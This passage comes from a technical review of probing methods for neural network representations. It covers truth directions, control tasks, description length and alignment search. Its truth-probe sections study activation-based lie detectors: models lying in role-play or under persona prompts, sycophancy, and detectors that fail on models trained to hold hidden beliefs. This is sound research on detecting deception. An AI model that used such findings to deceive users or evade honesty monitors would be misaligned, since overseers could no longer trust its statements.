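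The only ways to split four conditions into equal halves are by a, by b and by their exclusive-or. The table gives noise-free scores, with 0.5 for any probe that cannot beat a constant guess.

| Arrangement | Shattering dimensionality | Generalisation for a and b | Generalisation for exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, s = 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
| Flattened tetrahedron, s = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regular tetrahedron, s = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

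When the four combinations of two binary features, a and b, form the corners of a square, linear probes classify a and b perfectly but their exclusive-or only at chance, so the average accuracy across the three is 2.5/3, or about 83%. A probe for a trained on the edge where b = 0 also works on the edge where b = 1, because a increases in the same direction along both. Exclusive-or increases in opposite directions along these two edges, so a probe for it trained on one edge misclassifies every point on the other and has an accuracy of 0.

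The four points of a regular tetrahedron are equally far apart, so a linear probe can read any division of them into two pairs equally well. But each edge is perpendicular to the opposite edge, so a probe fitted on the two points of one edge can't separate the two points of the other. A researcher who reports only ordinary accuracy for feature a would give the square and the tetrahedron the same perfect score.

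The flattened tetrahedron shows that the two properties are compatible, and recordings from animals have some of the same structure. In an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Benna reports that activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus encodes several variables at once in a form that generalises. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys saw coloured cues for one of two contexts, with two sets of colours. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other (a correlation of −0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a linear probe fitted on one set also worked on the other. This kind of generalisation can therefore develop through training rather than being built into the architecture.

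If a probe fails under a new condition, fitting a new probe on both conditions together shows whether the failure comes from the representation or the training data. On the tetrahedron, the training data caused the failure, and the joint probe reads *a* perfectly because *a* no longer coincides with the product. For exclusive-or on the square, the cause is the representation, since a linear probe works within each condition but no single one works on both. The same was true of disc colour in Othello-GPT and "country" in the puzzle network.

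### Truth and negation

Truth probes are the best-studied example in language models. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the network failed on negated versions of the same statements, and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in its training data.

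Marks and Tegmark also found that linear probes that work on one dataset can fail on another. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate along one axis, but their order is reversed if the statements contain "not". Some layers later, the false-to-true directions for statements with and without "not" are roughly perpendicular, and later still they align. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" also separate in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

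Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe all of this with two vectors. Let τ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Their model of the activation vector is

f = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic. The vector t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P does so only for affirmative statements and has the opposite orientation for negated ones. This is the earlier example with the product direction included, since τp is the exclusive-or of truth and polarity with its sign reversed.

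On affirmative statements, a difference-of-means probe finds t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the truth-dependent part of its reading is

τ(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

The probe therefore transfers if t_G is the longer vector, drops to chance if the two are equally long, and reverses if t_P is longer. We would expect the three stages that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B if t_P is longer in early layers and t_G overtakes it later. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds the same sequence in probe scores. Probes fitted on simple affirmative facts are almost perfect from layer 4, yet their AUC on negated facts is about 0 in layers 4 to 10. They transfer well in the middle layers.

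Unlike the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not", this one has a natural meaning. The product τp is +1 when the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τp is +1. Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a feature, "close association", which matches truth on affirmative statements and is its opposite on negated ones. The probability a model assigns to a statement behaves similarly. In LLaMA-2-70B, its correlation with truth was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. A model plausibly first detects that Paris and France go together and then combines this with "not" to get the truth value, which would make association the basic feature in early layers and truth a derived one.

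Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors, t_G and t_P, from statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. After they removed differences between topics and averaged within each class, two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance. These components nearly coincided with t_G and t_P, but they accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or translated into German, did not produce a clear third component.

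On topics left out of the fit, their method was 93.9% accurate and ordinary logistic regression was 94.6% accurate. Most of the benefit therefore comes from including negated statements, and less from modelling the two vectors explicitly. The difference was larger on lies the model told in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding termites. Their method reached 94%, the difference of means 90% and logistic regression 79%, on 49 lies and 55 honest answers that they had judged unambiguous.

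Even for simple statements, the plane of t_G and t_P doesn't capture everything a linear probe can use to tell true from false. When Bürger and colleagues removed that plane, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Each topic apparently has its own features that correlate with truth, so a probe fitted on one topic can also fail elsewhere because it relies on them. Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth occupies at least two dimensions.

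### Truth probes on other tasks

Some of these probes fail in much the same way as a classifier that sees only a statement's wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains such a classifier to tell true "larger than" statements from false ones, then tests it on "smaller than" statements, where its accuracy is 0.00. Presumably it learns that a big first number means "true", which is always wrong in the new set. The published probes of Marks and Tegmark have accuracies of 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe behaves almost exactly like the wording classifier. The larger model's probe does not, but it is barely better than guessing, even though plots of the model's activations show a common direction for the two sets.

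A score near 0 is very different from a score near 0.5. A probe with an accuracy of 0.07 would score 0.93 if its answers were reversed, so the activations along its direction carry plenty of information about truth. A score of 0.5 along one direction doesn't rule out that information elsewhere in the layer.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted probes to predict whether an answer is correct, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on other question sets. Averaged over three of these sets, the AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. On a fourth, HaluEval, it was below chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe fitted on HaluEval reached 0.99. The two probe vectors were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. A probe's score depends on where the new data lie along its vector, so perpendicular vectors need not give chance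 performance. On HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes mostly ranked correct answers below incorrect ones.

Training a probe on several question sets at once raised its score on a held-out set by 23 to 42 percentage points for three instruction-tuned models, but by at most 5.2 points for the older GPT-2 models. The larger models seem to have a direction shared across question sets that a single set is too narrow to reveal, while GPT-2 shows little sign of one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly proposes that transfer from affirmative to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe.

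*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes for different tasks had a cosine below 0.5 and that transfer succeeded only between aligned probes. It takes this as evidence against a universal geometry of truth. But a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas random directions in the same space are nearly orthogonal. Low cosines between separately fitted probes also don't rule out a shared direction, since each probe may mix that direction with features specific to its task, as t_G + t_P does.

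*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests this by fitting a joint probe. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five types of truth each worked well on the other types, but they failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe fitted on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types. The joint probe, fitted on all the data, did well on every dataset. By the test described above, the separate probes failed because their training data were too narrow, not because truth lacks a linear representation.

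It is harder to establish whether that joint direction represents truth or just something that fits all the datasets used. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) address this by choosing test data in which truth does not coincide with the features that usually accompany it. They gave three language models system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and collected false answers to factual questions, along with true answers from the default assistant. Because the system prompt alone distinguishes the false answers from the true ones in this setup, they also placed both answers after the same persona prompt.

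In a separate test set, only the false answer follows the prompt's formatting instruction. The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the true answer appears in round brackets. The table gives the AUC of several linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Data used to fit the probe | Persona, different prompts | Persona, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
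| Honest and dishonest replies in the same chat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements plus instructed wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All the earlier probes in the table score well in the first column. Two of them fall below chance once the system prompt no longer reveals the answer, and all of them rank disobedient true answers below obedient false ones. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which uses nearly the same statements as the first probe, plus one more topic and yes-or-no questions that the model is instructed in the system prompt to answer incorrectly. On those questions the true answer is the disobedient one, so a probe has to separate truth from obedience.

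The perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, as they acknowledge. The result for personas is more informative because the probe was fitted without any persona data. However, a persona prompt is also an instruction, and giving a true answer means disobeying it. Format also mattered. A probe fitted on bare statements, without a chat layout, scored only 0.63 on the persona answers, compared with 0.90 for the first probe in the table.

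They do not claim to have found every such correlate of truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on their three tests for specific correlates, yet had an AUC of 0.17 when the answers shared a persona prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which introduced that probe, reports a related limit. Across 31 models, lie detectors improved with model capability on lies that a prompt had asked for, but every activation-based detector did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A judge that read those models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the models were selected in a way that favoured beliefs that appear in such reasoning.

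### Truth probes over a conversation

The data can also shift within a single text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a truth probe to Gemma 3 27B and tracked its output over a conversation. They used yes-or-no questions with balanced answers and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", so they could measure both a true and a false answer to every question. Their score, the margin, is the probe's output for the true answer minus its output for the false one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers higher overall than the true ones.

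A simple version of the probe failed after a prompt declaring "opposite day" and only two example questions with reversed answers, when its margin for basic science questions became negative. The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by the real answer, and used this more robust probe from then on.

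They then replayed two conversations written by other models. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly constant, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative in both conversations. This pattern held over most of the layers where the probe could distinguish true from false at all, from about a third of the way through the model. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation.

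The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% in each conversation. On questions about consciousness it fell from 86% to 36%, and on questions about chakras from 78% to 0%. (For consciousness, the "correct" answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" is the one a chatbot is supposed to give, which makes the chakra result easier to interpret.)

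Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as the explanation. When they scripted an argument in which the model took both sides on whether it was conscious, the readings flipped back and forth with the side it was playing. The readings hardly moved after a science fiction story, clearly labelled as fiction, about a civilisation inside the sun. Asking the model to critically review its claims about chakras raised the margin back towards zero but not above it. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

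The experiments mostly show particular answers changing position along a fixed probe vector, while the general questions keep their order along it throughout the conversation. The paper's title suggests a broader result, that the directions themselves change. The answers would move this way if the vector encoded "true according to the current speaker" all along, a variable that agrees with truth in an empty context and, to some extent, on general questions in any role. The opposite-day examples would not remove this ambiguity, because a speaker who follows the rules of a game need not believe the reversed answers.

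Pushing activations along the same direction can also have opposite effects in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction just before the answer. Pushing along it made the model say "yes" more often in an empty context and in the consciousness conversation, but less often after the chakra conversation. This direction comes from a different position in the text, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the truth direction measured at the answers.

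Von Klinski and colleagues obtained a much more stable result on the same model. Their probe's AUC stayed at 0.90 or above when Gemma 3 27B played flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Lampinen and colleagues' probe was less stable even though its training data also included reversed answers. Von Klinski and colleagues used a short system prompt and settled facts, and read the activations at the end of the reply. Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Running both probes on both sets of prompts would show which difference matters. A probe could also be fitted jointly on general and topic questions, before and after the conversation. If one linear rule orders all of them by truth, the model still represents the facts about chakras linearly while it denies them, and the original probe was detecting the role the model was playing.

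## How powerful a probe should be, and whether the network uses what it finds

If no single linear rule fits all the data but a more flexible probe succeeds, the layer may store the feature in another form, or the probe may have computed the feature from other information in the layer.

A probe that is too weak misses features that later layers read easily, such as "country" in the puzzle network. If it is too powerful, it can compute a feature that the network never formed, as the nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT may have done with disc colour.

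*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports a probable case of the second error in ELMo, a 2018 language model. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to tag each word's part of speech. A probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the hidden layer detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately, then combined them.

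### Why unlimited decoding is uninformative

Suppose a layer turns every input x into a different activation vector f = g(x). Then g has an inverse, and any function F of the input is also a function of the activations:

F(x) = F(g⁻¹(f)).

If a network gives every input its own activation vector, a probe without limits could reconstruct the text and compute anything about it, such as whether its number of letters is prime. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that transformers with random weights almost surely meet this condition, ignoring rounding. An unlimited probe would therefore succeed even on a network that has learned nothing.

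Measuring the total information in a layer has the same problem. Mutual information, the standard measure, can never be higher between a feature and the activations than between the feature and the input, and the two are equal if the layer preserves the input. All layers that preserve the input therefore contain the same information about a given feature, whether or not the network has been trained. A meaningful score has to account for how much computation the probe does.

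### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measure a probe's capacity to memorize by giving it a second task with random answers. For part of speech, they assign each distinct word a random tag and keep that tag wherever the word occurs. The sentence provides no help, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

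Suppose a layer gives each of 100 distinct words a fixed vector, and each word has a yes-or-no label. A probe with enough hidden units can learn both the real labels and 100 labels chosen by coin toss. Its accuracy is 1 on both, so its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 0. A linear probe in 20 dimensions might also learn the real labels perfectly, but by Cover's result it can fit almost none of the random labellings perfectly. If it gets 75% of the random labels right, its selectivity is 0.25.

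The table gives some of the results for ELMo, in percent. The untrained network in the last row has random weights but takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Probe and layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Much smaller hidden layer, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
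| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large hidden layer gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its small advantage is weak evidence of a nonlinear code. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain probes, did little to improve selectivity for probes with hidden layers. The last two rows show that similar accuracies can have different sources. ELMo's second layer barely beats the untrained network at tagging, but it makes individual words harder to identify, so the probe on that layer probably relies more on something ELMo learned about grammar.

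The same rows show a weakness of the measure, which is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The probe has the same form in each row, yet its control accuracy ranges from 65% to 76%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection. Its own method had a control accuracy of 74%, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but its other tests suggested the opposite. The representation can still contribute when the tags are random, because random tags are easy to learn from a layer that stores word identity in a clear form.

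### Description length

A probe that needs few examples has found a clearer pattern than one that reaches the same accuracy after many. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this idea into a score, which is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has the same activation vectors but not the labels.

In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, the total is

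L = t₁ log₂ K − the sum over later blocks of log₂ p(labels in the block),

where p is the probability from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. Confident, correct predictions cost almost nothing, and mistakes are expensive.

Suppose the 100 words occur 1,000 times in total. Encoding a label takes 1 bit before the probe can predict it and about 0.1 bits afterwards, when the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.93. If one rule determines the real labels and the probe learns it from 20 occurrences, encoding all the real labels takes 20 + 98 = 118 bits. The probe has to learn random labels word by word, so encoding those takes 100 + 90 = 190 bits. The probe's final accuracy is the same in both cases.

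A second version, the variational code, includes the cost of the probe's weights:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[the sum over inputs i of log₂ p(yᵢ | fᵢ)].

Here yᵢ is the label and fᵢ is the activation vector. Both sides agree in advance on α, a distribution over weights, and β describes the fitted weights and how precisely they need to be known. The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far β departs from α and is larger for a more complicated probe.

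On ELMo's word vectors, before the model adds any context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on part of speech (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode with the online code, compared with 173 for part of speech. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their code was never shorter. In another test, accuracy was only slightly higher on the trained first layer (97.8%) than on a version with random weights (95.7%), but the code was about a third shorter (192 kilobits compared with 294).

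Code length still depends on the type of probe and the size of the dataset. A short code also doesn't show that a feature is linear, since a nonlinear rule can be easy to learn from a few examples.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of probe part of the definition. Let V be the set of probes that a researcher allows, including probes that ignore the activations. The usable information about a feature z is

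I_V(f → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | f),

where H_V(z) is the lowest average surprise, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct value, that a probe in V can reach without seeing the activations, and H_V(z | f) is the lowest it can reach with them. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

In the four-point example, half of the texts mention a country, so H_V is 1 bit. Linear probes with a logistic output cannot reduce this uncertainty, because the two classes have the same average position. The usable information about "country" is therefore 0 bits for linear probes. Quadratic probes can get arbitrarily close to certainty, so for them it is 1 bit. For "food", the usable information is 1 bit for both families.

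Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds nothing to what the message contains but makes it readable. Similarly, the layer after the puzzle layer adds no information about "country" but makes it readable. For linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the feature.

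The definition doesn't determine which family to use. A larger family needs more data for a reliable estimate, because the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove grows with the family's complexity.

### How researchers use these measures now

The ELMo scores are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use all three measures. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original control task, which gives each word a random tag. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it for probes that predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Copying from early positions in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all vectors at a position the same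 random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Against the second control, all 50 probes in the main results had positive selectivity, with average AUC differences of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A control task with random labels measures memorization only if the labels are attached to something that recurs in the test data, such as a word, a topic or a position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If every input gets its own random label, nothing learned in training applies to new inputs, so even a very powerful probe scores at chance on held-out data, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

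Full shuffling does provide a baseline, which is useful for graded features. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the target values ten times and reported

error reduction = 1 − (probe error / average control error),

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one no better than the baseline.

Researchers disagree about which description-length code to use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the online code gave much tighter estimates, whereas Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed. The online code is easier to apply because it uses an ordinary probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear representation can contain a lot of information in total but little usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a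 version of usable information that scores individual inputs. The score can be negative, which means that the probe would have predicted the label better without seeing the input.

### The case for linear probes and its limits

The main argument for linear probes is that the next layer also begins with weighted sums, so one of its neurons can select any feature that a linear probe can read. A linear probe also has little ability to combine features, so its success is better evidence of what the layer represents than a large nonlinear probe's would be. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were selective without any tuning.

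However, the next layer can compute more than weighted sums. Two ReLU units are enough to compute distance from zero, as in the puzzle network, so a network may be able to use a simple nonlinear code almost as easily as a linear one. Hewitt and Liang also found that nonlinear probes did better at predicting which word each word depends on grammatically. A probe with two hidden layers reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for a bilinear probe, which multiplies the vectors of two words, after they had chosen both probes' settings for selectivity. The small recurrent networks with onion representations used information that neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could recover.

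It therefore makes sense to start with a linear probe and add only as much flexibility as the next few layers have. Even then, a high score shows only that the information is available. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength and put successful probing near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

### Distributed alignment search

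The edits to Othello-GPT used directions that a probe had found. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS searches directly for directions along which edits have the predicted effect. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether the first two objects are equal, and then looks for a part of the layer that plays the same role.

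1. Choose a layer, a number of dimensions r for the variable, and an initial rotation R.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and rotate both activation vectors with R.
3. Replace the first r numbers of the rotated base vector with those from the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Calculate what the algorithm would output for the base input if its intermediate variable had the value from the source.
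6. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to this answer, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
7. After training, repeat the swap on new pairs and count how often the outputs match. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that outputs "true" when both of its inputs are 1. Its layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the results sum to more than 1.8. For inputs (0, 1), the layer contains (−0.34, 0.94), and for (1, 1) it contains (0.60, 1.28). With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the first input's value should change the answer to "true". Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the rotation is undone before the swap, each coordinate equals one of the inputs. The swap then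 gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) after rotating back, and the sum of 1.88 produces "true".

In a larger experiment, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (both equal or both unequal). DAS found directions for both intermediate comparisons with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues found that this apparent variable could be split into the identities of the two words. Swapping both identities has the same effect as swapping the relation, since later layers can work out the relation from the identities. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't show that the layer has already computed the variable.

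DAS also requires the researcher to choose r. Boundless DAS, an extension from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns r as well, by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. Boundless DAS does not help if the proposed algorithm is wrong. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the name "what-then-where" for proposing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. Sutter and colleagues cite that paper as showing that several algorithms can fit the same network.

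### Nonlinear alignment maps

A rotation assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace. To find nonlinear codes such as the one for "country", a researcher could replace the rotation with any invertible function, called an alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on this function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

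- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer gives each input its own activation vector.
- In every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation vector.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The argument is similar to the one about unlimited probes. Since each input has its own activation vector, a flexible enough map can place the value of any variable in a chosen coordinate. After a swap, the map can also send the result to an activation vector that produces the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

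The experiments suggest that such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on a small three-layer network doing the two-pair comparison task. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, which would suggest that the intermediate comparisons are no longer stored there. Accuracy with nonlinear maps was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

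They then gave Pythia language models texts in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes. With random weights, the alignment was perfect. These models do not meet the last assumption, so the experiments include cases the theorem does not cover. In the largest model, a rotation's score came close to perfect only at the end of training and roughly tracked the model's own progress on the task.

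Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A restricted map may miss nonlinear codes, but with an unrestricted map the test passes almost automatically. They find no principled way to choose a point between these extremes.

Sutter and colleagues' own results suggest a partial answer, and they conclude that generalisation should count for more in such tests. When the training and test texts used different names, the nonlinear maps failed on the test texts, so they had probably learned facts about particular names. Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. For an algorithm whose variable was a copy of the first object, all the maps stayed near 50% even on familiar data, which they attribute to the maps still being too small. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they are not entirely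 reliable either.

Another argument is that linear maps may lose little in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. It counts circular representations of weekdays as linear features with several dimensions. This evidence is useful but not very strong, because most searches used linear maps and would have missed such a case. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out theoretically which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve an algorithm's fit. Until such theory sets a clear limit, an interchange score from a flexible map needs the same controls as a flexible probe, including an untrained network and test inputs with new content.

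### Edits through dormant directions

Restricting the map to rotations does not remove every false positive. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in which an edit changes the output through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Consider a layer with three numbers and a feature s that is +1 or −1:

f = (s, 0, s), output = 2f₂ + f₃.

The first number carries the feature but does not affect the output. The second is dormant because it is 0 for every normal input, although changing it would change the output. The network uses the third.

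Suppose we swap the reading along (1, 1, 0)/√2 between a base with s = −1 and a source with s = +1. The base vector changes from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output changes from −1 to +1. The swap also works in the other direction, so its interchange accuracy is 100%. But swapping only the first number or only the second has no effect on the output. The combined swap works because the first number, which the network ignores, varies with the feature, and swapping along the shared direction turns that variation into a change in the normally dormant second number, which affects the output.

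Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an edit may legitimately involve directions the network ignores, as summarized in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The example supports this, because swapping along (1, 0, 1)/√2 also changes the ignored first number, but it produces exactly the source's activation vector and takes effect through the number the network uses. The better warning sign is that the first edit sets the dormant number to a value it never has on normal inputs.

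Checking for unusual values does not catch everything, however. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but that the rest of the model doesn't use. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping values along a direction halfway between the two can make a difference in gender change the verb, even though nothing in the model connects them. They call the result a parasite feature.

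With rotations, this depends on scale. Suppose the value along the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and both sentences have singular subjects. If the gender neuron is −1 for the man and +1 for the woman, the swap raises the verb value only from −1 to 0. If the neuron is −2 and +2, the swap raises the verb value to +1, the normal value for a plural. A linear map that can also stretch the activations can reach +1 even with the smaller range. In experiments with maps slightly more flexible than rotations, parasite features appeared in pretrained models on both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

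Applying the parts of an edit separately exposes both problems in these small examples. In a real network, the researcher first has to find out which directions the later layers ignore, and those directions can depend on the input.

### What to do about a gap between linear and nonlinear scores

Suppose a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one on the same layer, using the same metric and held-out inputs, and the gap remains when both probes are refitted on other random splits of the data. The tests below start with those that are easiest to run and interpret.

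1. Change the label. Fit linear probes for related variables, such as the feature relative to the current player or speaker, or its product with a feature that is already known to be linear. If one succeeds, as ownership did in Othello-GPT, the layer represents that variable linearly, and the nonlinear probe may have computed the original one from it. With many candidates, some will succeed by chance or because the layer is wide, so the successful one needs fresh data. If they all fail, the right variable may simply not be on the list.

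2. Slice the data. Fit a separate linear probe for each value of another feature. If the probes succeed but point in opposite directions, as for "country" in texts with and without a food, the code depends on that other feature. If one direction works in every slice but the threshold has to change, or if the linear probe fails mainly on inputs with many active features, interference is the more likely cause. Failure in every slice rules out only a simple dependence on the feature used for slicing, and small slices make overfitting more likely.

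3. Fit a quadratic probe, preferably on a few directions. If it closes the gap, squares or products are enough to read the feature. One dominant eigenvalue suggests a size code, while two of similar size and opposite sign suggest a product of two different readings. If linear probes can already read both factors, the probe may be doing the multiplication itself. A failed quadratic probe does not exclude a more complicated code, such as an onion representation.

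4. Compare with random labels and an untrained network. Attach the random labels to words, topics or whatever else recurs in the test data. If the nonlinear probe gains as much over the linear one on these labels, memorization can explain the gap. If the gap is just as large in an untrained network, training did not create it. A larger gap on the real task in the trained network shows that training made the feature easier to compute, but not that the network computes it. It is also worth shuffling all the labels once, because a score above chance would then point to a mistake such as the same texts appearing in both the training and test data.

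5. Test transfer. Fit both probes on some topics or conditions and score them on others. If the nonlinear probe keeps its advantage, it has found a rule that is not specific to the training topics. If it loses it, a joint fit on all conditions shows whether narrow training data were to blame. Good transfer is still compatible with a feature that the network never uses.

6. Intervene. Change the feature in the form that the earlier tests suggest. For "country" in the four-point example, an edit that always adds the same vector would fail even though the code is real. Compare the effect with edits of the same size in random directions, check that the new activations resemble normal ones, and apply the parts of the edit separately. If the output changes as predicted on new inputs and other behaviour stays the same, later layers respond to this code. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because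 the network may not use the feature, may hold another copy of it elsewhere, or may need several coordinates to change together.

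## Effects on sparse autoencoders, steering and concept erasure

The tests in the last section start from one named feature, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to find all of a layer's features at once, without labels. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations to change the network's behaviour, and concept erasure removes a feature from the activations. All three rely on directions, so overlapping directions and nonlinear codes affect them too.

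### Reading once and reading again

A sparse autoencoder consists of many latents, each with one vector for reading the activations and one learned direction for rebuilding them. The learned directions together form its dictionary. The usual encoder computes all the readings in a single step,

h = σ(Wᵀf + c),

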